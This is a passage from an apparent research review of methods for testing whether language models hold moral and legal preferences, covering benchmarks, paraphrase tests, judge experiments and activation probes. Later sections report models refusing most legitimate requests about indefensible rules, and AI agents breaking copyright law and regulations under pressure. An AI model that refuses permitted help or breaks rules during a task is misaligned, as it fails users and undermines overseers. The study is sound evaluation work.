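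A deeper assumption is that each option has a strength at all. If a model judges disloyalty worse than desecration, desecration worse than cruelty, and cruelty worse than disloyalty, no set of strengths can reproduce its choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for such cycles. They had each model pick the worse of two short descriptions of wrongdoing, using pairs that covered seven moral principles. The pairs came in six bands of severity and were shown in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the models. In 36 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. In only 8 did the model follow a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

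Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistency, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm first with one order and second to last with the other. The count of 26 slightly overstates the problem, because a swap between two nearly equal principles counts as much as a complete reversal. Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the model's first-token probabilities, with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons before answering might be more consistent.

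Their result on averaging is more worrying for anyone estimating a. Averaging each model's choices over all twelve sets gave a clear ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, but none of the individual sets had that ranking. Averaging over both orders does remove a constant bias towards the first option, since the bias raises the log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. A tester should still check, before averaging over scenarios, that a has the same sign in most of them.

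Additive models do work tolerably in at least one professional setting. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical cases with two defensible recommendations each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They labelled each recommendation as promoting, violating or neutral towards four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Then they fitted

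ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w(v) Δ(v)

where Δ(v) is how much more the first recommendation favours value v than the second does, and w(v) is the weight the model gives that value. Each w is a version of a. Ten of twelve models gave the four values clearly unequal weights. GPT-5.2 leaned heavily towards doing good and Claude Opus 4.5 towards avoiding harm, while the 25 physicians who took the same test leaned as a group towards autonomy.

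These weights depend on who labels the cases. When Chandak and colleagues had other physicians relabel the cases and re-estimated the weights, the value with the largest weight stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. A weight for "legal duty" would have the same problem, because lawyers may disagree about which plan the duty favours.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses swapped pairings to test whether models pick up a person's values or a surface feature that accompanies them, a procedure called "confound-then-deconfound". The prompt first shows the model 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user has made between two AI agents. The agent the user preferred always combines the same value with the same surface feature. For example, one user always picks a legal assistant that avoids causing harm and reports often over one that corrects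 past mistakes and reports only when necessary. The value and the reporting habit predict this user's choices equally well.

The test question then reverses the pairing. One assistant avoids harm but rarely reports, while the other corrects past mistakes and reports often. The model must predict which assistant the user would choose. The deep value generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the surface feature.

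Six of the values were duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and five were basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition and security. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, and the researchers kept 20 of them after crowdworkers rated them for shallowness, neutrality and breadth. Each model received 12,000 prompts, made from 50 combinations in each of eight fields, three lengths of history and ten test questions.

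Ashkinaze and colleagues checked the materials on people in three ways. Participants who had read definitions of deep and shallow preferences rated the values about one standard deviation deeper than the surface features. When told which value a user preferred, participants predicted in 91% of 200 trials that the user would choose the option expressing it. In 98% of 210 trials, participants correctly matched an option to its combination of value and feature. So the options express what the researchers intended. But no people took the test itself, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

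The mean rate across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta was 0.30, and every model scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored lowest at 0.23 and Gemini 2.0 Flash highest at 0.40. Showing the model 40 past choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate was higher for some values, reaching 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Asking models to reason step by step lowered the overall rate to 0.25, possibly because their rationales often mentioned the surface features. Telling them to follow the user's underlying values raised it only to 0.33.

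The test question is a swapped test, so a rate of 0.30 means that a − b is about −0.85. The surface feature therefore counted for more than the value. The models may still have picked up the value, because a = 2 with b = 2.85 gives the same score as a = 0 with b = 0.85. A matched test on new items would have distinguished these cases, but the benchmark has none. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which value a user preferred, the models predicted the choice correctly 95% of the time, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring a value from examples rather than in applying one.

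Following the surface feature isn't always a mistake, since someone who has chosen frequent reports forty times may well want frequent reports. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models or over time may be more informative than the raw rate.

The benchmark does not test how normative training affects a model's own choices. It involved no training, and the models predicted a stranger's choices from examples in the prompt rather than making their own. The tested models are also well behind current ones.

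The procedure would also work for training, though, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a next step. A developer could fine-tune a model on decisions in which the cautious plan always uses the language of obligation, then test it on plans with the phrases swapped. A corpus of court opinions naturally contains much the same confound, because judges who require someone to take care nearly always use the vocabulary of duty.

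### Rules for writing the items

A benchmark that measures a rather than b needs several kinds of item. The table gives one of each for the heaters.

| Rule | Example item | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Include plain-language versions | "Hold the heaters until an engineer has tested them" or "Sell the heaters this week" | A value that appears only when its vocabulary does |
| Put borrowed vocabulary on the wrong side | "To optimise the schedule, hold the heaters" or "In line with our obligations, sell the heaters" | A preference for the vocabulary itself |
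| Paraphrase the facts | "Three customers returned heaters with melted casings" becomes "The returns include three heaters whose casings had melted" | A verdict that hangs on one phrasing |
| Reorder the options | The plan to hold comes first in half the runs and last in the other half | A habit of choosing the first option |
| Use cases where frameworks disagree | A regulation forbids supplying untested heaters, and a charity wants 200 tonight for unheated homes in a severe frost | Crediting one framework with a choice that all of them support |
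| Give no cue that ethics is at issue | "Plan how to clear these 4,000 heaters by the end of the quarter. The sales figures and returns log are attached." | Mistaking an answer to an ethics exam for default use |

Swapped vocabulary is the hardest of these to write well. Adding "in line with our duty of care to customers" to the plan to sell the heaters would make a false statement. A model that rejected the plan because the statement was false would be wrongly scored as indifferent to the vocabulary. "To protect our profits, hold the heaters" has a different problem, because it gives a new reason for holding them. The borrowed phrase should change the style and add as little information as possible, and people who don't know the hypothesis should confirm that the swap doesn't change the facts or the consequences.

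*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows how strict a paraphrase check can be. In one item, a dog and a watercolour painting are out in the rain, and the model must decide which to bring under an awning first. The rewriter had to keep the objects, numbers, exposure time and order of options, and could not add hazards or moral rules. Each paraphrase then had to pass separate judgements on whether it kept the meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read naturally, and changed the wording. It also matters who selects the items, and when. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of phrases built to separate moral content from cue words. The hypotheses were written down before any model was run, and annotators who had seen no model output decided which pairs to keep.

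A model whose answers don't depend on the facts would pass a test made only of paraphrases, so the test also needs pairs of items with nearly the same wording but different meanings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a pair that describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves and one who pays off debts before buying food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 for the first to −0.32 for the second, while the rating from one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models rose from 3.70 to 3.81. For the heaters, a tester could change "melted casings" to "scratched casings" and expect a model that prioritizes safety to choose to sell them.

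The form of the question also matters. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes three questions about the same case: whether reporting someone is right, whether people report in such cases, and "Do you report?" Training on moral philosophy might change a model's answer to the first question but not the other two. The third comes closest to testing the model's own choice, although the answer is still a statement rather than an act.

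### How much verdicts move

Measurements from 2026 suggest that ordinary paraphrase now has a fairly small effect on language models' moral verdicts, although older work gave them a reputation for changing with every rewording. Chandak and colleagues rewrote the value-laden phrases in their clinical cases at five levels of intensity and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fewer than 9% of answers differed from a model's usual choice, which was not reliably more than the 3% that differed when the text stayed the same. The rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed the meaning, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable shift from paraphrasing across 262 matched prompts in four models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models each gave the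 same verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 paraphrase pairs. This is consistent with the larger studies, but ten pairs are too few to add much evidence.

These studies tested whether rewording the same content changes a model's verdict. None set out to replace everyday language with legal or philosophical vocabulary, so they don't measure b. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) calls it a "vocabulary trap" when incidental wording changes a verdict although the morally relevant content is the same, and treats this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

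Other changes to the presentation have much larger effects. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They altered the posts or the instructions and recorded how often four models changed their verdict.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
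|---|---|
| None (the same question asked again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail altered, added or removed | 7.5% |
| A remark inserted to sway the verdict, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No verdict requested | 55.0% |

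The last row is directly relevant to default use, because the prompt contained only the story, with no instruction to judge. The models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%. In 21% of cases they gave no verdict, and they mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model sorted these free-form replies into categories, and two human annotators agreed on the category only 66% of the time, so sorting errors probably account for part of the 55%. The annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is more reliable. The four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Even so, a tester who asks for a verdict may be measuring a stance that the request produced.

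Emotional words can also shift models' verdicts. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases such as "Feeling joy" to descriptions of an act without changing the act itself. The models generally rated the act as more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. In a set of paired claims, one reasonable and one not, the added emotion reversed the models' ordering in up to 20% of cases. Larger models shifted less, and human annotators did not show this pattern of shifts. Some of the effect may be defensible. Remorse raised the models' ratings, for example, and a person's remorse about an act is information about that person.

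*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to emotionally charged material that has no bearing on the case. These distractors shifted the probabilities of the models' verdicts, but the moral values the models invoked did not vary significantly. A tester who classified only the stated values would therefore have missed the shift in verdicts.

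Sensitivity to context can be appropriate. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed facts that many people think are morally relevant. They stated the benefits of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a family member. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer averaged the results over three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so phrasing is an unlikely cause. The models responded most to the stated benefits, while the 132 people in a companion survey responded most to family ties.

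Such variations can help identify the framework a model uses. If a model decides by following rules, its choices should hardly change when the text spells out the benefits of breaking one, whereas a utilitarian model's choices should change a lot. In the frost example, the tester could vary the number of freezing households from 2 to 200 and plot how often the model supplies the untested heaters. If training on statutes had increased the weight of legal rules, the model would refuse more often at every number of households, whether the scenario used plain or legal language.

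Stability is weak evidence that a model has acquired a value. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model in moral argument, which cut its reversals under reordering to 6.6%. But putting four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut them to 2.1%, and arbitrary examples cut them to 4.3%.

### What benchmarks of moral reasoning score

Most well-known benchmarks of moral ability don't measure preference. Some, such as ETHICS, score whether a model's verdict matches a human label. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that such tests use prepackaged scenarios that already highlight the moral features, and reward the verdict rather than the reasoning. They propose scoring five abilities instead: identifying what matters, weighing it, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. *Moral Competence Before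 Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues (2026) call the underlying worry the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

*MoReBench* (2025) tries to score reasoning rather than verdicts. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular person's interests or to avoid a harmful recommendation. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it. The score is, in effect, the share of the total weight that the answer earns, and an answer earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. On average, the tested models satisfied about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only about 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other logically.

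This score measures competence, and the researchers took care to exclude preference. They had experts write strong analyses that reached opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets of analyses scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). An answer that favoured selling the heaters could therefore score as high as one that favoured holding them, provided it addressed the danger to customers.

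Each prompt in MoReBench-Theory, a companion set of 150 dilemmas, specifies which of five ethical theories the model should use. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for utilitarianism, against 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism. These differences show that models are better at applying some theories when told to. They don't show that models prefer those theories, although the researchers describe the result as partiality towards certain frameworks.

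Even as a measure of competence, the score depends on how the question is asked. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave models the same task as the experts, which was to write the criteria. On 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of what the experts listed, while its ordinary answers scored 71%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 86% and 54%. They conclude that models can identify far more of the moral features of a case than their essays contain. Part of the gap reflects the format, because long lists make coverage easier and the models' criteria included many considerations that the experts' lacked. The rest resembles the gap between competence and default use, although even the ordinary prompts asked for a moral analysis.

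Wording affected the graders too. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points even though the answers stayed the same.

Competence scores are still useful alongside a crossed choice test. Suppose that training on law and ethics raises a model's MoReBench-Theory score by ten points, raises b, and leaves a unchanged. The model has become better at making moral arguments and more responsive to the language used in them, but it still sells the heaters as often as before.

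## Experiments that set legal rules against sympathy

Judges cite statutes and precedents in their opinions regardless of what actually decided the case, so an opinion is about as hard to interpret as a model's memo on heaters. Legal scholars have therefore tested judges with crossed designs, which pair each version of the law with each version of the parties.

The experiments address an old dispute about how judges decide. Formalists hold that the facts, the applicable law and precedent explain judges' decisions. Legal realists hold that the law leaves judges considerable freedom, which they use according to their morals, politics or view of good policy. On the most sceptical account, the attitudinal model, judges decide on political grounds and add the legal doctrine afterwards. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) extend the dispute to language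 models by asking whether doctrine shapes their reasoning or only supplies words for a result they reached in another way. This report calls the first causal use and the second fluency.

In one study, seven models predicted how the European Court of Human Rights would rule on freedom of assembly. Giving the models material from the Court's guide to the doctrine brought their outcomes and reasons closer to the Court's. The doctrine therefore affected the substance of their answers, but a model can use doctrine to predict a court's rulings without giving that doctrine any weight in its own choices.

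Legal scholars call these crossed designs factorial experiments. Researchers vary the precedent and the defendant's character and check whether each change alters the outcome, so they can test the influence of precedent and sympathy without relying on anyone's written reasons.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave just over 30 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal issue was whether aiding a war crime requires "specific direction", meaning support aimed at the crimes themselves. Each judge received one of two non-binding precedents. One required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the other did not, which favoured affirming it.

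The researchers also used two versions of the defendant. One, Ante Horvat, deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. The other, Borislav Vuković, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers treated this difference as legally irrelevant. They later gave the same case to 91 law students.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They told the model it was an appeals judge and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that affirmed the conviction, calculated from the group differences Posner and Saran report.

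| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When precedent favoured affirming, every judge affirmed Vuković's conviction but only 40% affirmed Horvat's. The students and GPT-4o treated the two men almost the same. Switching the precedent changed GPT-4o's affirmance rate by 22 percentage points on average, and the students' by 31.

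GPT-4o followed precedent only in this relative sense, since it still affirmed most convictions when precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect it had learned that appeal courts usually affirm. The judges, by contrast, affirmed Horvat's conviction about twice as often when precedent favoured reversal as when it favoured affirming. With only about eight judges per version, that difference could be due to chance, and the size of the sympathy effect is also uncertain. Other experiments suggest that the effect is real. Researchers writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy report that judges were more likely to strike down a jail's strip-search policy when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although the ruling would cover every inmate.

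None of the judges' explanations mentioned sympathy, and only 16% discussed policy, compared with 63% of the students' explanations and none of GPT-4o's. Based on the explanations alone, a reader would take the judges for formalists and many of the students for realists, which is roughly the reverse of how they decided.

Twelve of fourteen further runs with other models and settings also produced results closer to the students'. A few of these models did respond to sympathy, and one responded in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it worked partly from summaries. But those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

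### A car accident in two states

The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. Beatrice Parker had been severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment at $750,000. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas capped such damages at $250,000.

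The experiment varied three factors with two levels each, giving eight versions of the case. The case was before a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies a standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both friends lived. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the friends lived in the other state. Details such as a job as a paramedic or a history of dealing drugs made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic party.

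In one version, the court is in Wyoming, the accident happened in Kansas and Parker is the sympathetic party. Wyoming's rule requires Kansas law, whose cap on damages would cost her $500,000. Sympathy favours Nebraska law, which would give her the full amount. Of the three judges who received this version, only one applied Kansas law, and the other two invoked a public policy exception. When Rodgers is the sympathetic party, law and sympathy both favour the cap, and both judges who received that version applied it. If the case is heard in South Dakota instead, Nebraska law applies because the friends lived there. Each change alters one possible reason for the decision and keeps the rest of the story the same.

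In *Silicon Formalism* (accepted October 2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials, 25 times for each version. In all 200 runs, it chose the answer that the experimenters counted as correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The table combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions.

| Court | Accident in | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
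| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

This time sympathy had no reliable effect on the judges either. They applied the cap in 33% of cases when the defendant was sympathetic and 29% when the plaintiff was. Judges followed the law less often when it required the cap (9 of 28) than when it required full damages (23 of 33). Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, whoever she was, but they add that the sample is too small to establish this. In about half of their errors in South Dakota, the judges also mistakenly looked at where the friends lived at the time of the trial rather than at the time of the accident.

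GPT-5 was correct in all 200 runs, so its error rate on these materials is probably below 1.5%, though this is weak evidence about other disputes. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while weaker models scored between 50% and 92%, and none showed a sympathy effect. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the friends' home state every time, even in Wyoming, where that is wrong. If the experiment had been set only in South Dakota, GPT-4.1 would have received a perfect score for following the law.

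### What "correct" means

The experimenters decided in advance which answer was correct, and for South Dakota their choice is open to challenge. Under that state's standard, courts consider the place of the injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the centre of their relationship. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard permits only one outcome, so a judge who applied the law of the accident state may have used the discretion it allows. In Wyoming, where the rule is clearer, the judges were correct in 10 of 13 cases, which is below GPT-5's score, but the sample is very small.

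A realist could go further and say that the judges who avoided the cap were right. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and Kansas's did so in 2019, after the experiment. On this view, part of a judge's job is to soften a law that produces injustice, and a model that never does so is a worse judge.

Posner and Saran lean towards that conclusion in *Judge AI*, arguing that GPT-4o decided like students and that students are not better judges than professionals. But students may be worse judges overall and still apply a precedent more carefully in a one-hour exercise, which weakens the argument.

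Following a rule does not always mean following its wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) independently varies whether an act breaks a rule's text and whether it defeats the rule's purpose. For example, someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes may break the text of a rule against shoes without dirtying the floor it was meant to protect. People take both text and purpose into account, and earlier studies found that models' judgements of such cases correlate highly with people's. Anyone who trains a model to "reason legally" has to decide how much weight to give purpose and justice before treating 100% compliance as the best possible score.

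### Why the models look like formalists

Posner and Saran offer two explanations. Developers may have built in a guardrail that makes models uphold the rule of law, or the models may have absorbed what Posner and Saran call the official story of judging, in which judges apply the law and do not make it. Judicial opinions and textbooks present this account and leave out whatever else influenced the judge.

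Testing a base model could help separate the two explanations, since it has been trained on the official story but has not had the assistant training that would install a guardrail. Neither study tested one. If the official story is the cause, training on more court opinions should make a model even more formalist. Posner and Saran give a related reason for not fine-tuning GPT-4o on opinions. Because opinions don't mention sympathy, training on them would be unlikely to teach a model to consider it.

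A simpler explanation than a guardrail or a learned story is that the model understood the law and followed instructions. Both studies told the model that it was a judge, gave it the briefs and asked it a legal question. Such a model would give the same answers even if it never considered the law in any other setting. The 100% score is therefore strong evidence that the model can apply the law in this case, but hardly any evidence that it uses legal reasoning by default.

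Posner and Saran varied GPT-4o's instructions in the war crimes case. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged Horvat's later good works but dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it affirmed Horvat's conviction every time and defended the result on policy grounds. They take this as a sign that respect for formal law is deeply ingrained in the model. But a realist has good policy reasons to convict someone who helped an army commit atrocities, so affirming the conviction doesn't prove that the model is formalist.

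Two other prompts gave GPT-4o a role other than judge. As a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, according to Posner and Saran. As a subject in a social science experiment, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as it had in the role of judge. This is some evidence that its formalism doesn't depend on the word "judge". Still, the prompt included the legal papers and a question about whether to affirm a conviction, which is a strong cue to reason like a lawyer.

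Models seem easier to sway outside the courtroom. Their answers shifted when Sauter and Schirmer added vivid suffering or a family tie to a dilemma. Those dilemmas differ from the court cases in many ways, so the courtroom role may not explain the difference. An experimenter could test this by giving the same model the same facts with and without the role.

The perfect scores also make it hard to test whether a legal corpus changes a model's behavior. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both general-purpose models, reached 100% without special legal training. If a developer trained a similar model on a million court opinions and it scored 100%, the result would not show whether the opinions had any effect. The test needs a starting model that sometimes departs from the law, or a setting in which it does.

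### Telling a model which norm to apply

In some moral dilemmas, the law rejects the utilitarian approach of counting lives. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground, because human dignity forbids the state to weigh lives against each other. An English court also refused to balance lives in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* in 1884.

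In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested whether models intended as legal aids would apply such a norm when told to. They gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, mostly variants of the trolley problem, in which intervening sacrifices some people to save others. One instruction described human dignity as absolute, much as German law does. A second allowed dignity to be weighed against the number of lives saved, and a third was to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often two of the models intervened.

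| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity against lives | 89% | 73% |
| Save the most lives | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 mostly ignored the ban on trading lives. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others, and GPT-4 chose to kill her almost every time, whatever the instruction. The third model, GPT-3.5, declined to choose in 69% of cases under the absolute rule but in only 5% when told to save the most lives.

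Engel and colleagues conclude that o3-mini follows a strict rule but does not balance dignity against lives. The first claim is well supported. The second is less certain, because someone who sincerely balances the two might still save the larger group about three-quarters of the time. Engel and colleagues also report that the models intervened more often than people did (64% against 52%), though some of the human answers came from an online trolley-problem game.

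All three models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, the formalism seen in the court experiments may not carry over to other settings. GPT-4o kept close to the law when given a courtroom setting, briefs and a precedent, but GPT-4, an earlier model from the same developer, disregarded a legal principle stated in plain terms.

### Law and morality as two preferences

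Law and morality can require opposite acts, so training could strengthen a preference for only one of them. The request for heaters in a severe frost can show this conflict more clearly if the heaters are no longer dangerous. Suppose engineers have tested 200 of them and found them safe, but a regulation forbids supplying them until an inspector signs a certificate, and the inspector is away until Monday. On Friday night a shelter with forty residents loses its heating and asks for the heaters. The law requires the retailer to refuse. A utilitarian would deliver them, and so would most people who recognise a duty to rescue.

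To measure the two preferences, a tester can vary the law and the need separately. Let N be 1 in a severe frost and 0 in mild weather, and let L be 1 if the regulation applies and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the share of runs in which the model delivers the heaters, a simple model of its choices is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = mN − lL

where m is the weight of the residents' need and l is the weight of the legal ban. The table shows a model that starts with m = l = 1 and three possible results of training.

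| | Mild, no ban | Frost, no ban | Mild, ban | Frost, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Law counts double | 50% | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| Need counts double | 50% | 88% | 27% | 73% |
| Both count double | 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |

In the last row, training has doubled both preferences, but the model's choice in the conflict case hasn't changed. A tester who looked only at that case would conclude that the corpus had no effect. Using one score for "legal and moral reasoning" would also be a problem, because the tester would not know whether to count a delivery in the frost as a success or a failure.

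The same four versions can test default use if the tester changes the model's role. In one prompt, the model is a judge deciding whether the retailer broke the regulation. In another, it is a warehouse assistant planning the evening's deliveries. The shelter's request is among the orders, the regulation is in an attached handbook, and the manager doesn't mention law or ethics. A merely competent model will apply the ban as a judge but may overlook it as an assistant. If the model applies the ban in both roles, and delivers when the handbook contains no ban, the law is affecting its choices even when nobody asks for legal reasoning.

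Existing studies that don't cast the model as a judge give mixed results. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), all eight models judged Heinz's theft of the drug justified when pressed to decide, which puts morality above the law. But the case is famous, and a model can approve of a theft in a story without having to act on that judgment.

Models are much less willing to help real-seeming users break a bad rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help in getting round rules, some just and some indefensible, including one from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. They sent the requests to 18 model configurations with no system prompt. The models declined 75% of the requests about indefensible rules and 96% of those about just ones. Even when helping needed no dangerous knowledge, they declined 60%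 of the requests about indefensible rules. A grading model classified over half of the answers about indefensible rules as discussing what might be wrong with the rule, but human reviewers found that it counted such discussion too generously.

These refusals look like a preference for rules over morality, but they could equally come from a trained habit of refusing. The habit also does little to stop a model from breaking rules when it does the work itself. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that AI agents doing commercial tasks tended to put the task ahead of US copyright law. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), twelve models faced the same regulation under identical conditions, and their compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points. Money, managers' demands and pressure from employees all caused large failures to comply. Stating the penalty could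 even encourage a violation, because the agent could then weigh the penalty against the benefits of breaking the rule.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) comes closer to setting rules against sympathy in ordinary work. Its benchmark checks each action an agent takes against regulations and puts pressure on the agent, including through appeals to empathy. When agents did well at their tasks under pressure, their compliance often fell sharply.

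*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a design that would suit a study of legal training. It gives agents harmless-looking requests that could lead to a breach of EU law, with and without the relevant legislation and an instruction to comply. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the agent depends on this reminder. If training on legal texts made a model consider the law by default, it should comply more often without the reminder, which would reduce the difference between the conditions.

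## Probing activations for ethical and legal frameworks

If the warehouse assistant delivers the heaters to the shelter despite the ban, the delivery alone doesn't show whether it missed the regulation in the handbook or took the ban into account and gave more weight to the cold. Researchers who can read the model's activations can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts some property of the text or of the decision. In 2026 several researchers trained probes for moral theories, moral concerns and principles of constitutional law. Most of these probes scored well, but it is much less clear what they had detected.

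### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about danger to customers. The researcher writes 1,000 requests to clear stock, half of which include a sign of danger such as a melted casing. The researcher runs the model on each request and saves the activations from a chosen layer at the last token of the prompt. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each request, usually thousands of numbers long. The researcher labels each list 1 if the request includes a sign of danger and 0 if it doesn't.

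The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts this total up or down, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, p, which is the estimated probability of danger. An algorithm adjusts w and b until p is high for requests labelled 1 and low for requests labelled 0, while the model stays fixed. For example, with two activations instead of thousands, if h = (1.2, 0.4), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 1.5 and p is 0.82, so the probe predicts danger.

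The researcher then tests the probe on requests that weren't used to fit it. If it classifies 95% of them correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might compute the property from other information in the activations.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations represent the danger, which they must do for the model to base its decision on it. The probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. Another probe could probably detect whether the manager wrote in French, which has no bearing on the heaters. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model favours safety, because an assistant helping a fraudster hide the danger would need the same information. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the activations.

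### Memorised labels and telltale words

A probe can also score well by learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorisation. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo's activations could contain no information about the random tags beyond which word was present, so the probe had to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

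selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

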